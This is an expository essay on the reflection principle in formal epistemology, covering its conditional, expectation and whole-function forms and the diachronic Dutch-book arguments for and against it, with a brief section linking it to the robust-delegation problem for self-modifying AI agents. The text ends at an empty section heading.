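# Trusting one's future credences: the reflection principle and delegation to a future self

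## Credences, updating and the question of trusting a later self

The reflection principle is a proposed rule about how a rational person's present beliefs should fit with the beliefs she will hold later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen named it in 1984. Roughly, someone who supposes that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain should, on that supposition, be 70 per cent confident of rain now. Philosophers have argued over the rule ever since, partly because people can foresee being drunk, forgetful or deluded. Researchers who study machines that could rewrite their own programs now face a closely related question about when an agent may hand a decision to a later version of itself whose thinking it cannot work through in advance.

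Suppose a weather forecaster prepares the forecast for the 6 p.m. news from forty-eight hours of data and puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent. More data will come in overnight, and she will revise the forecast for the 8 a.m. news. At 6 p.m. she cannot know what number she will announce in the morning, but she knows how she works, so she can have opinions about what it will be. Those opinions should be consistent with her current 50 per cent.

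*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) describes a weather forecaster who writes up his updating procedures in a training manual. Suppose a reader of the manual finds that every possible run of overnight data would bring the morning figure for the chance of rain below 20 per cent. A listener deciding whether to take an umbrella would normally wait for the 8 a.m. news or, if she couldn't wait, use the 6 p.m. forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one. But anyone who has read this manual can tell, before any overnight data arrive, that the evening figure is too high to serve as that estimate.

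Van Fraassen supports the complaint with an argument from track records. Suppose a cruder forecaster announces "rain" when his probability of rain is above two thirds, "no rain" when it is below one third, and "some chance of rain" in between. Take 100 days for which he announced "rain" the evening before and retreated to "some chance of rain" in the morning, as his procedures guaranteed he would. If it rained on 75 of those days, he was too cautious in the mornings, and if it rained on 55, he was wrong on 45 of the evenings. No number of rainy days would make both sets of announcements good. The argument doesn't involve bets and assumes only that the forecaster cares about being right. It doesn't show which of the two forecasts is at fault, because a sound evening forecast followed by a foolish revision would produce the same record.

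### Credence, price and expectation

In a simpler example, a box holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, shows it to nobody, and will toss it tomorrow.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Write P for a person's present credences. She gives each coin credence 1/2, so her credence in heads is

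P(heads) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12,

or about 0.583. A conditional credence is a credence on a supposition. Her credence in heads given that the coin is the biased one, P(heads given biased), is 2/3. In general P(A given E) is P(A and E) divided by P(E), and here that is 1/3 divided by 1/2.

Credences connect with action through prices. The fair price of a bet is the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell it. If a ticket pays 12 dollars on heads and nothing on tails, its fair price for her is 7 dollars. Conditional credences also correspond to prices. If the seller refunds the ticket when the coin turns out to be the fair one, the bet stands only if the coin is biased, and its fair price is 8 dollars, two thirds of the prize.

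The expectation of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by one's credence in it. The 7 dollars is an expectation, calculated as 7/12 of 12 dollars plus 5/12 of 0 dollars. The quantity can also be a credence. Suppose a friend will inspect the coin overnight and tell her at 8 a.m. which one it is. Her later credence in heads will be either 1/2 or 2/3, and tonight she thinks these are equally likely. Her expectation of her later credence is therefore 7/12, the same as her present credence in heads.

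That calculation assumed that she will respond to the friend's report by conditionalization. This means that when she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in A is her old conditional credence P(A given E). If she learns that the coin is biased, her credence in heads rises from 7/12 to 2/3, which was already her conditional credence in heads given that the coin is biased. Weaker evidence changes her credence less. If she sees a single trial toss land heads instead of receiving a report, her credence that the coin is biased rises from 1/2 to 4/7, and her credence in heads on the next toss rises only from about 0.583 to about 0.595.

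In *Temporal coherence*, a set of lecture slides, the statistician Michael Goldstein insists on the difference between conditional credence and later credence, which are easy to confuse. The 8 dollars is a price she sets tonight for a bet with a refund clause. Her actual belief tomorrow, after she hears from the friend, is an event in the world, and Goldstein sees no obvious link between the two. She might mishear, think of something overnight that had not occurred to her, or simply fail to conditionalize. Van Fraassen goes further and denies that conditionalizing on evidence is the only rational way to change one's mind. Anyone who agrees with him needs some other account of how present and later opinions should be related, and he offers reflection as part of one.

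### What it could mean to trust a later self

In ordinary speech, "I trust my later judgment" can express at least three attitudes, and much of the dispute over reflection is easier to follow if we distinguish them.

One reason to trust a later credence is the expectation that it will be accurate. A common measure of accuracy is a squared penalty. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome. Goldstein, following the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, defines a person's expectation of a quantity as the number she would name if she faced such a penalty. With her present credence of 7/12, she expects a penalty of 35/144. With the credence she will have after the friend's report, she expects 34/144. The gain is small because the two coins are so alike, but it gives her a reason to think that her later self will be the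 better judge of this toss.

A stronger attitude is to adopt the later credence as soon as one knows what it is. If she learned tonight that her credence in heads tomorrow will be 2/3, she would move to 2/3 at once. The reflection principle concerns this kind of trust, which does not follow from expecting the later self to be more accurate. Suppose she is excitable in the mornings, so that on hearing "biased" she will jump to 0.7 instead of 2/3, while on hearing "fair" she will settle correctly on 1/2. Tonight she still expects her later credence to be more accurate than her present one, with a penalty of about 0.237 against 0.243. Yet if she learned tonight that her later credence will be 0.7, she should infer that the coin is biased and move to 2/3, not 0.7. She would be treating her later credence as evidence and correcting for its known fault.

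The remaining attitude is to let the later self act. The listener who puts off the umbrella decision until after the morning news does this, and so does our coin-watcher if she waits until tomorrow to decide whether to buy the ticket at 7 dollars. Tonight the ticket is worth exactly its price to her. Tomorrow she will buy it if the coin is biased and leave it if the coin is fair. But for this to be sensible, her later self needs more than good credences, since a later self with a craving to gamble might know exactly which coin it is and still buy the ticket at any price. Ulysses, who gives van Fraassen's paper its title, expects both his beliefs and his actions to go wrong. He foresees that while the sirens sing he will believe that the rocks mean peace and happiness, and that he will steer toward them. He does not want to adopt that belief now, and he makes sure that he cannot act on it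 then.

### Where the question arose

To ask these questions, we must allow credences about credences. The statement P(p_later(heads) = 2/3) = 1/2 means that her credence is now 1/2 that her later credence function, p_later, will assign 2/3 to heads. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an account of such higher-order credences in "Higher Order Degrees of Belief" (1980). Goldstein came to the question about later credences from statistics. In "The Prevision of a Prevision" (1983), he argued for a principle about the present expectation of a later expectation ("prevision" is de Finetti's word for expectation). Van Fraassen published "Belief and the Will" a year later, and has since written that he did not know at the time that Goldstein had given essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle.

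Van Fraassen and Goldstein differ over how much authority the reflection principle has. Van Fraassen holds that a state of opinion that violates it is incoherent, much like asserting "it will rain and I do not believe that it will rain". Goldstein's requirement is weaker. In his slides, Doctor Jekyll makes one set of judgments today and, as Mister Hyde, another tomorrow. Each set may be perfectly rational in itself, and neither logically constrains the other.

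Goldstein does think it is often reasonable for present preferences to follow known future ones. Present preferences cannot bind later ones, since new information or a new insight may turn up. But if a person already knows what she will prefer tomorrow, the possibility of surprise no longer gives her a reason to disregard it. He therefore proposes that if she knows now that tomorrow she will not strictly prefer B to A, she should not strictly prefer B to A today. In the coin example, whatever the friend reports, tomorrow she will either prefer a ticket on heads to a ticket on tails or be indifferent between them, so she should not strictly prefer tails tonight. Goldstein says outright that this is not a requirement of rationality, since Jekyll can consistently hold that Hyde's judgment is inferior to his own. Trust in a later self is therefore a substantive opinion about that self, which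 somebody could reasonably lack.

### Relying on a successor one cannot simulate

The later self in the coin example has heard from a friend but is no cleverer than the present one. An agent may also expect its later self to think better, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as one of the basic problems for any agent that is part of the world it acts on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote the survey, which first appeared online in 2018, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence. They use the term robust delegation for the problem of how an initial agent can make sure that a much more intelligent successor will pursue the initial agent's goals. The initial agent holds all the power in the sense that it decides what its successor will be like, while the successor holds all the power in the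 sense that it is much more intelligent.

The successor may be a machine that people build, a machine's improved version of itself, or the same agent some years later. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between these cases, because to an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings, its future self is "just another part of the environment", which it must predict and influence like anything else. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the web version of this part of the survey, compares the problem to royal succession and to founding an organisation that will keep to its purpose. Delegation is difficult partly because the initial agent may be unable to write out exactly what it wants. It also delegates to avoid doing all the work itself, so a successor that did only what the agent had already worked out would be of little use.

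Demski and Garrabrant observe that a driver visiting a new city plans her route but not her individual steps, which she trusts her later self to manage. Standard decision theory has trouble describing this kind of trust because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent can compute the best policy now, so if it knows that its later self will choose rationally, it also knows which choice that self will make after each possible observation. It therefore never has to trust its later self without being able to predict that self's choices.

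The question of trusting a later self comes up constantly for agents with limited computing power. The reason is Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you cannot predict all its moves, though you may foresee some of them, such as an obvious recapture.

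In a comment beneath the entry, a reader correctly objects that a person with enough paper could work out all of Deep Blue's moves by hand. This shows that the principle is about resources. The calculation would take far too long to be useful in a game, so the person at the board has to form a view of the machine's play without it.

The surer one is of a chess program's strength, the surer one is that it will win and the less sure where it will move next. According to Yudkowsky in *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its game against Kasparov, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations. That gave them good grounds for the abstract belief that its choices would be directed effectively at winning.

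An agent that approves a successor, or a change to its own program, has to rely on grounds of that sort. It needs a general claim that whatever the successor observes, the action it then takes will serve the goal, because the agent cannot check those observations and actions one by one. The coin-watcher can list her possible later credences, 1/2 and 2/3, and say what evidence would lead to each, but someone who relies on a stronger reasoner cannot. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways that trust in a later self can fail. Agents that trust their later selves because they trust whatever their own reasoning yields fall into inconsistency, by way of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If they instead trust their later selves for no reason, they tend to stay consistent but can put a task off forever, each time confident that a later self will do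 it.

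## What the reflection principle says, in its several forms

Van Fraassen's 1984 version of the principle takes one proposition and one possible later credence at a time. For every proposition A and every number r,

P(A given p_later(A) = r) = r,

provided that P(p_later(A) = r) is above zero, since otherwise the conditional credence on the left has no value. This is the conditional form. The coin-watcher satisfies it if she will conditionalize on her friend's report, but not if she expects to be excitable and jump to 0.7 on hearing that the coin is biased.

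### The expectation form, and why it is weaker

By the laws of probability, her present credence in A is a weighted average of her credences in A on each supposition about what her later credence will be. If the conditional form holds, each of those credences equals the later credence supposed, and therefore

P(A) = the sum, over every possible r, of r × P(p_later(A) = r).

The right-hand side is her present expectation of her later credence, so the conditional form implies the expectation form, which Goldstein reached from statistics.

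The converse fails. Suppose a manager will interview a job candidate tomorrow, and let A be the proposition that the candidate would do the job well. She thinks it equally likely that the interview will leave her with credence 0.8 in A or with credence 0.2. She also knows that interviews impress her too much. Of the candidates she rates at 0.8, only 60 per cent do well, and of those she rates at 0.2, 40 per cent do. Her present credence is then

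P(A) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5,

and her expected later credence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.5. The expectation form holds for A. Yet P(A given p_later(A) = 0.8) is 0.6, so the conditional form fails. She will be overconfident whichever way the interview goes, and the two errors cancel in the average.

The errors no longer cancel if we apply the expectation form to the proposition "A is true and tomorrow my credence in A will be 0.8". Her present credence in this is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If she knows tomorrow what her credence in A is, she will give the conjunction 0.8 if that credence is 0.8 and 0 if it isn't, so her expected future credence in the conjunction is 0.4.

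The same argument works for any A and r. Let X be the proposition that p_later(A) = r. A later self who is certain of its own credences will give "A and X" credence r if X is true and 0 if X is false. The expectation form then requires that P(A and X) = r × P(X), and dividing by P(X) gives the conditional form. So if the expectation form holds for every proposition, and the later self is sure to know its own credences, the conditional form holds too. Samet (1996) proves a general theorem of this kind in *Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards*. He calls a present credence function "invariant" if it equals its own expectation of the later one, and "Bayesian" if it agrees with the later beliefs when conditioned on them. The theorem is that a credence function is Bayesian exactly when it is invariant and gives probability 1 to the later self's being certain of its own beliefs.

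The second condition matters, as a small example of Samet's shows. The present self gives credence 1/2 to each of two possible states of the world, and the later self will be 2/3 confident of whichever state is wrong. The expectation form holds for every proposition here, since 1/3 and 2/3 average to 1/2. But on the supposition that the later self will be 2/3 confident of the second state, the present self's credence in that state should be zero, because the first state must be the actual one. The later self cannot be aware of its own credences, because if it noticed that it favoured the second state, and knew that it always favours the wrong one, it could infer the first.

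### General Reflection

In 1995 van Fraassen restated the principle as General Reflection, which requires a person's present opinion about something to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have about it at a given later time. He made the change partly because people often have no precise credence. Someone who thinks rain is at least twice and at most three times as likely as not has an opinion that runs from 2/3 to 3/4, and that interval can still be compared with the opinions she foresees.

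The reflection principle also has a version for beliefs that don't come in degrees. Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow will bring rain, snow or hail, but his rules for revising beliefs will make him rule out hail by morning, whatever reports come in overnight. If it does hail, he will have replaced a true belief with a false one by following his rules. Van Fraassen regards this as a design flaw in the rules. The forecaster could reply that hail is impossible, but then his belief was only ever "rain or snow", which does lie within the range of beliefs he could hold by morning.

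General Reflection is very weak when applied only to the credence in A. The manager who foresees a later credence of 0.8 or 0.2 could now have any credence between those numbers, even 0.7, which is well above the 0.5 she expects on average. But van Fraassen means "opinion" to cover expectations of quantities as well as credences in propositions, which lets him derive the conditional form in a few lines.

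Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Tomorrow the manager will buy it at price r if her credence in A is then exactly r, and otherwise she will do nothing. Let q be her net gain. It is 0 if she does not buy, 1 − r if she buys and A is true, and −r if she buys and A is false. Tomorrow, knowing her own credence, she will expect q to be 0 whatever happens. If her credence is not r, there is no purchase. If it is r, her expectation is r × (1 − r) − (1 − r) × r, which is 0 again. The range of her possible later expectations of q has therefore shrunk to the single number 0, and General Reflection requires her present expectation of q to be 0 as well. Writing X again for p_later(A) = r, this means

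(1 − r) × P(A and X) − r × P(not-A and X) = 0.

Rearranging gives P(A and X) = r × P(X), which is the conditional form. The ticket is only an aid to picturing q. Van Fraassen treats q as a bare quantity, and his derivation does not involve anyone's preferences.

For the overconfident manager, take r = 0.8. Half the time she buys nothing. The other half, she pays 0.8 for a ticket that tonight, on the same supposition, she would value at 0.6. Her present expectation of q is therefore −0.1, which is outside the range. Her credence in A and her expected credence both satisfied General Reflection, but her expectation of q does not.

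The derivation applies to agents who have precise credences, can form opinions about their own opinions, and are always entirely right about what their current opinions are. Van Fraassen sets aside cases such as the philosopher David Christensen's example of a person who believes to degree 0.95 that she has no belief stronger than 0.90. For agents who meet the conditions, the converse also holds. The conditional form implies the expectation form for every proposition, and hence for every quantity. Since an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, the agent's current opinion must then lie within the range of her possible future opinions.

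### Conditioning on the whole of the later opinion

One can also suppose everything about the later self's credences at once. Write p for a complete credence function that she might have tomorrow. The requirement is then that

P(A given p_later = p) = p(A), for every A and every such p.

In Spohn's (2023) statement of the reflection principle, present probabilities conditional on tomorrow's probabilities having certain values should equal those values. The usual definition of a Bayesian agent refers to facts she has learned for certain, but Samet (1999), in *Bayesianism without learning*, shows that the whole-function condition characterizes Bayesian agents without referring to such facts. This is useful when a later self will have changed its mind for reasons that nobody could write down as a sentence it learned.

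This form implies the conditional one. Several functions p may give A the credence r, but her credence in A is r on the supposition that any particular one of them will be hers, so it is also r on the supposition that one or another of them will be. The logician Haim Gaifman found a case that satisfies the conditional form but not this one. There are three possible worlds, and the present self gives each a credence of 1/3. The later self divides its credence equally between worlds 1 and 2 in world 1, between 2 and 3 in world 2, and between 3 and 1 in world 3. Its credence that world 2 is actual is therefore 1/2 in worlds 1 and 2, and the present self's credence in world 2, on the supposition that one of those two is actual, is also 1/2. The conditional form holds for every other proposition too. But the later self has a different credence function in each world, so on the supposition that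 it will have the function from world 2, the present self is certain that world 2 is actual, while that function gives world 2 a credence of only 1/2.

The example depends on a later self who is unsure of its own credences, and even then it is fragile. If we add a fair coin toss unrelated to the three worlds, the conditional form fails for the proposition "world 1, or world 2 with heads". The later self gives this proposition a credence of 1/4 in world 2 and a different credence in the other worlds. So, on the supposition that the later credence is 1/4, the present self is sure of world 2 and gives the proposition 1/2. Such cases give little reason to prefer one form to the other. According to Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, the conditional, expectation and whole-function forms are equivalent, when they hold for every proposition, if the party one defers to is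 certain of its own credences and has all of one's evidence and more.

### Chance, experts and Moore's paradox

Replacing the later credence in this formula with objective chance gives the requirement that P(A given that the chance of A is x) = x. Objective chance is the physical probability of an event, such as a biased coin's landing heads. Philosophers often call this requirement Miller's principle, after David Miller. David Lewis's Principal Principle (1980) adds that the equation should still hold given any further "admissible" evidence, roughly evidence that bears on A only by bearing on its chance.

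Later credences do not have this authority. Suppose the coin-watcher sees a single trial toss instead of hearing from her friend. Her credence in heads will become about 0.595 if the trial lands heads and about 0.567 if it lands tails. If she now supposes only that her later credence will be 0.595, her credence in heads on that supposition should be 0.595. If she also supposes that the chance of heads is 2/3, she should move to 2/3 and disregard her later credence.

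Deference to another person is more like reflection, and it makes sense where that person knows what one knows and more. A viewer who defers to a forecaster about rain should stop deferring if he has looked out of the window and she has not. Van Fraassen resists treating reflection as deference to an expert who happens to be oneself, even though a later self who forgets nothing has all of one's present evidence. He grants that reflection can look arrogant, because one would never trust somebody else's opinion in the same way, but suggests that the arrogance may be an illusion created by the first-person point of view. He compares it to an author writing in her preface that the book must contain errors. She may well be right, but by writing this she no longer asserts everything that follows. Spohn, who extends reflection to forgetting and other unfavourable changes, also denies that his extended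 principle is a special case of deference to experts.

The first-person character of reflection matters most when the principle concerns one's present credence. This synchronic form is P(A given p_now(A) = x) = x, and it is trivially true for someone certain of her own credences. It implies that P(A and p_now(A) = x) cannot exceed x, so nobody who satisfies it can be 90 per cent confident that "it will rain and my credence in rain is 0.3". This is a probabilistic version of Moore's paradox, in which "it will rain and I do not believe that it will rain" may be true of a person although she cannot coherently believe it.

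If we replace today's credence with tomorrow's, the algebra stays the same, but the result is not odd in the same way. A person could sincerely assert "It will rain, and tomorrow morning I will think rain unlikely" if she expected someone to mislead her overnight. Van Fraassen acknowledges that Moore's paradox concerns only current opinion. He extends the point to later opinion by appealing to the commitments a person takes on in managing her beliefs, so the paradox alone doesn't establish reflection.

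### What a reflective person may still expect

Someone who follows the reflection principle can still expect her credences to change. The coin-watcher who awaits her friend's report is certain that her credence in heads will move by 1/12, either up or down. A person may even know which direction is more likely. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that her keys are at home, and is about to look, should be 90 per cent sure that her credence will rise to 1 and 10 per cent sure that it will fall to 0. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, equals her current credence of 0.9, as the expectation form requires.

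Reflection also doesn't require confidence that the later credence will be correct. With only a trial toss to go on, the coin-watcher will end up at 0.595 or 0.567, while the chance of heads is either 1/2 or 2/3. She is certain tonight that tomorrow's credence will not match the chance, yet she satisfies the conditional form. She may also suspect that her later self will be badly calibrated. Van Fraassen allows for an unknown factor s, such that her credence in A, given a later credence x and that factor, is s times x. If the manager thought that a rating of 0.8 was equally likely to deserve correction to 0.7 or to 0.9, she could still take 0.8 at face value. Her trouble is that, although she can't tell tonight whether tomorrow's number will be too high or too low, she knows that if it is high it will be too high.

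Under the expectation form, the more confident someone is now, the smaller the chance they can assign to a large loss of confidence later. Van Fraassen imagines that he has just read a convincing article and is 98 per cent sure that croissants are healthy, although he knows that he often changes his mind about such things. If his credences are precise, he can assign at most a 4 per cent chance to later falling to 0.5 or below. Even at 4 per cent, he would have to expect to become certain in every other case to keep the average at 0.98. Most people who have followed dietary advice for a few years would put the chance of such a fall higher than 4 per cent.

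His answer is that his later opinion will probably be vague. He may then think only that croissants are at least one ninth as likely to be healthy as not, which gives a range from 0.1 to 1 that includes 0.98. This saves the principle but weakens it, because the vaguer the foreseen opinions are, the less General Reflection rules out. He also admits that the answer doesn't help someone who is completely certain of something now and gives some definite chance to being less than certain of it later.

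## The betting argument for reflection and its critics

In "Belief and the Will", van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a betting argument. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already used Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. For example, if someone would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it lands tails, a bookie can sell her both and make 20 cents however the coin lands. Van Fraassen's bookie offers some of his bets today and one tomorrow. This is a Dutch strategy, a plan of bets offered over time that together guarantee the agent a loss, even though she considers each one fair when he offers it.

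### The horse race

Let H be the proposition that a horse called Table Hands will win a coming race, and let E be the proposition that tomorrow morning, before the race, a bettor's credence in H will be 1/3. Today her credence in E is 0.4, and her credence that E is true and Table Hands loses is 0.3. Her credence that he loses, conditional on E, is therefore 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so her credence in H, conditional on E, is 0.25. Reflection requires her credence in H, conditional on E, to be 1/3.

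The bookie sells her three tickets today. If E turns out to be true, he buys one of them back in the morning.

| Ticket | Price today | She receives if E is false | She receives if E is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if E is true and Table Hands loses | 0.30 | 0 | 2/3 (the bookie buys it back) |
| Pays $0.75 if E is false | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pays $1/12 if E is true | 1/30 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Total | 0.75 + 1/30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

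Each price is the prize multiplied by her credence that she will win it: 1 × 0.3, 0.75 × 0.6 and 1/12 × 0.4. The morning price is also fair, because if E is true, her credence that Table Hands will lose is by then 2/3, so the first ticket is worth 2/3 of a dollar to her. Yet she has paid 1/30 of a dollar more than she gets back, whether or not E is true and whichever horse wins.

Together, the tickets at 0.30 and 0.45 form a single bet against Table Hands at a price of 0.75, with a refund if E is false. If E is true, she sells that bet the next morning for 2/3 and loses 1/12. The small ticket on E makes her overall loss the same whether or not E is true. In general, the bookie's profit is P(E) multiplied by the gap between the later credence and the present conditional one, here 0.4 × 1/12. The overconfident manager, who expected to lose 0.1 on average by buying at her later prices, would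 lose 0.1 for certain to a bookie who used the same method.

As an argument for reflection, the story has four premises:

1. Each bet is fair, by her own credences, when the bookie offers it.
2. The bookie never knows anything relevant that she does not know.
3. If bets that she considers fair are certain to lose her money, something is wrong with her opinions.
4. What is wrong is an irrationality in her present opinions.

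### Seeing the loss coming

Isaac Levi (1987) and Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), objected that a sensible person would never buy the tickets. Each is fair on its own, but she knows that if E is true, she will sell the first ticket for 2/3 in the morning. Given this, buying the tickets guarantees a loss of 1/30, while sending the bookie away costs nothing.

That refusal protects her only if the bookie stays away. Suppose he will return tomorrow whatever she does today and, if E is true, offer her 2/3 of a dollar for a promise to pay him a dollar if Table Hands loses. In the morning she will think this fair and accept. By her present credences, the promise will then cost her 3/4 of a dollar on average, so she expects to lose 0.4 × 1/12, or 1/30 of a dollar, on tomorrow's deal. Turning down today's tickets doesn't reduce that expected loss, and buying them doesn't increase it, since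 they are fair.

In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, Skyrms (1993) shows that she will buy if the person running the strategy pays her a small premium on every transaction. The strategy still profits as long as the premiums add up to less than the guaranteed profit. At half a cent for each of the three tickets and for tomorrow's deal, she prefers buying to refusing, even though she knows what will follow, and she still loses at least 1.3 cents. Skyrms took the objection as a reason to adopt a stricter definition of a Dutch strategy, one that allows for people who look ahead, and found that the betting argument for conditionalization met the stricter standard. He also believed that he, Maher and Levi largely agreed by then.

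So looking ahead doesn't always protect her from losing money. But the calculation also shows that she expects no loss on anything she buys today. All of the expected loss comes from a deal she can't stop, which her later self will make at a price she already thinks is wrong.

### What the bookie has to know

A bookie who knew which horse would win could take money from anybody, so his profit wouldn't show any fault in his customers. Van Fraassen's bookie doesn't need such knowledge. Today he needs to know only the agent's credences, but in the morning he must find out whether E is true, because he buys the ticket back only if it is.

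In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla argues that the loss is guaranteed only if the bookie never misjudges her credence. Suppose her credence in H is 1/3 in the morning, but the bookie misjudges it and stays at home. If Table Hands loses, she collects a dollar on the first ticket and 1/12 on the third, and comes out 30 cents ahead. People do misjudge one another's credences, so the loss is not certain.

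A defender of the argument could reply that the bettor knows her own credence, so it is fair to give the bookie the same information. Rescorla denies that she must know it. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a credence is exactly a given number or differs from it in the fourteenth decimal place. People also make larger errors. For example, a defence lawyer who is almost sure that his client is guilty may persuade himself that he has an open mind.

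Some philosophers have answered that mistakes about one's own credences are irrational, and have offered Dutch books to prove it. If you are certain that your credence in rain is 0.9 when it is really 0.8, you will bet that it is 0.9, and you are bound to lose. Rescorla, following Sherrilyn Roush, replies that this sense of "bound to lose" is too weak to show irrationality, because your credence could have been different. Someone who bets on heads after a coin has landed tails out of sight is bound to lose in the same sense, since the coin could have landed heads, and nobody calls her irrational.

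So in the horse race, the second premise holds only if the bettor can identify her own credences without error and shares them with the bookie.

### Two bettors with one purse

Even a certain loss may not show that a bettor is irrational. Suppose a married couple share a bank account. The wife's credence that Table Hands will lose is 3/4 and the husband's is 2/3. A bookie can sell her a one-dollar ticket against the horse for 75 cents, buy the same ticket from him for 67 cents, and leave the account about 8 cents short whether or not the horse wins. Neither spouse is irrational, and neither has to adopt the other's view. In 1991 Christensen used this kind of case against the betting argument for reflection. The bettor who buys at 0.75 and sells at 2/3 is like the couple, except that her disagreement is with her future self. According to Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009), Christensen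 holds that a person's opinions at different times don't have to agree any more than different people's opinions do.

If that is right, the best-known betting argument for conditionalization also fails. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis. Suppose a second bettor has credences in W, the proposition that it will rain overnight, and in "W and Table Hands loses" that are again 0.4 and 0.3, so P(H given W) is 0.25. But she is disposed to raise her credence in H to 1/3 if she learns that it has rained. The bookie sells her the same three tickets, with W in place of E, and buys the first one back if it rains. She loses 1/30 of a dollar in every case. On Christensen's view, her present conditional credence and her later credence in H merely differ, as the husband's and wife's credences do.

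Briggs thinks this concedes too much. People reason and plan over time, which they could not do if their earlier and later selves had no more in common than two strangers. A person may change her mind, but she should not adopt a policy for changing it that makes no sense by her present standards. The second bettor has such a policy. She can decide tonight what to conclude if it rains, and by her own reckoning she is going to draw the wrong conclusion.

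The first bettor may only be predicting what will happen to her, without having adopted any policy. Maher points out that reflection would require her, while sober, to be sure that if she ever becomes sure she can drive safely after ten drinks, she will be right. Her refusal to accept this is a sensible judgment about the effects of drink. But Maher allows that, under suitable conditions, it would be irrational for her to choose to bring about such a change in her beliefs.

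Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock proposed a milder defence in 1994. They describe a "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, corrects such errors when he notices them, and expects to overestimate that support as often as he underestimates it. Joe satisfies reflection. But according to Briggs, it doesn't follow that people with worse habits should copy him, just as people less virtuous than angels shouldn't copy the angels' policy of never apologizing. By 1995 van Fraassen himself had stopped using Dutch books to defend the principle.

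### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs wants to keep Lewis's argument while giving up van Fraassen's, and so must explain why a sure loss should count against Lewis's bettor but not van Fraassen's. The proposed reason is that being incoherent differs from suspecting that one is. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because her beliefs cannot both be true. Someone who believes that she holds both beliefs is doubting herself, perhaps on good evidence, and could well be right.

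Self-doubt can cost money even when all the bets are placed at once. Imagine a woman whose credences in heads and tails are 0.5 each, but who has credence 0.1 that these credences add up to 1.2. She will pay 2 cents for a ticket worth 20 cents if they do. If they don't, she loses the 2 cents. If they do, she gains 18 cents on that ticket, but the bookie can sell her one-dollar tickets on heads and on tails for $1.20 together, a loss of 20 cents. She loses 2 cents either way, although there is nothing wrong with her credences about the coin.

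Briggs's suppositional test is meant to identify cases like hers. It keeps fixed the bets that a person's actual credences lead her to accept, and checks how they would pay out in other possible situations, including ones where her credences are different. If the bets lose money in every situation, they reveal incoherence. If they lose only in situations where her credences would have led her to accept those same bets, they reveal self-doubt. The woman with the coin has actual credences that add up to 1, so tickets on heads and tails cost her a dollar. If her credences added up to 1.2 instead and those prices stayed fixed, she would break even on the coin and gain 18 cents on the other ticket, so her bets reveal only self-doubt.

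Suppose that in the horse race E is in fact false. The first bettor has bought her three tickets, and the bookie makes no offer in the morning. If E had been true and Table Hands had lost, those same bets would have left her 30 cents ahead. The bets don't lose in every situation, so by this test she is only self-doubting. She suspects that she will fail to conditionalize, and Briggs sees nothing wrong with that suspicion in someone who has reason for it.

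The test counts the second bettor as incoherent because Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that the bettor cannot be mistaken about her evidence. Without this assumption, it seems she could escape in the same way as the first. On a dry night the bookie buys nothing back, and we could then suppose that it had rained. But under Lewis's assumption, if she has learned that the night was dry, we may consider only situations in which it was dry, and she loses in all of them. Briggs then defends a qualified reflection principle for people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence.

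The philosopher Anna Mahtani objected in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that the two verdicts differ only because of what we count as evidence. We could suppose that E was true only because the first bettor might not know in the morning what her own credence is. If she does know, then "my credence in H is not 1/3" becomes part of her evidence, just as the dry night is part of the second bettor's, and we can no longer suppose it false. Her bets then lose in every situation that remains, so she is incoherent by Briggs's test. But we have only given her some knowledge of her own mind, and it is hard to see how that could make a reasonable person incoherent.

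Mahtani applies the point to a diner who is eating spaghetti and suspects that she may later forget this and have a credence of only 0.1 that she ate spaghetti. Briggs would call her self-doubting. But if somebody will also offer her a bet on what she ate, and her response will show her what her credence is, then by the suppositional test she counts as incoherent instead.

In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted that result and replied that a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize, not just do so by luck. Mahtani answers with the example of a spectator at a chess game. A reliable master tells her that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules and could work out which player it is, but she can't be bothered, so she guesses correctly. That may be irrational, but it is not obviously incoherent. A more careful spectator might run through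 the moves quickly, reach the right answer, and be confident but not certain that she had made no mistake. On Briggs's view, she would be incoherent too.

The reply also defeats the purpose of the test, which was to distinguish people who fail to conditionalize from people who only suspect that they will fail to. Mahtani concluded that, without a better test, the betting arguments for reflection and for conditionalization must either both succeed or both fail.

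### When the evidence may be false

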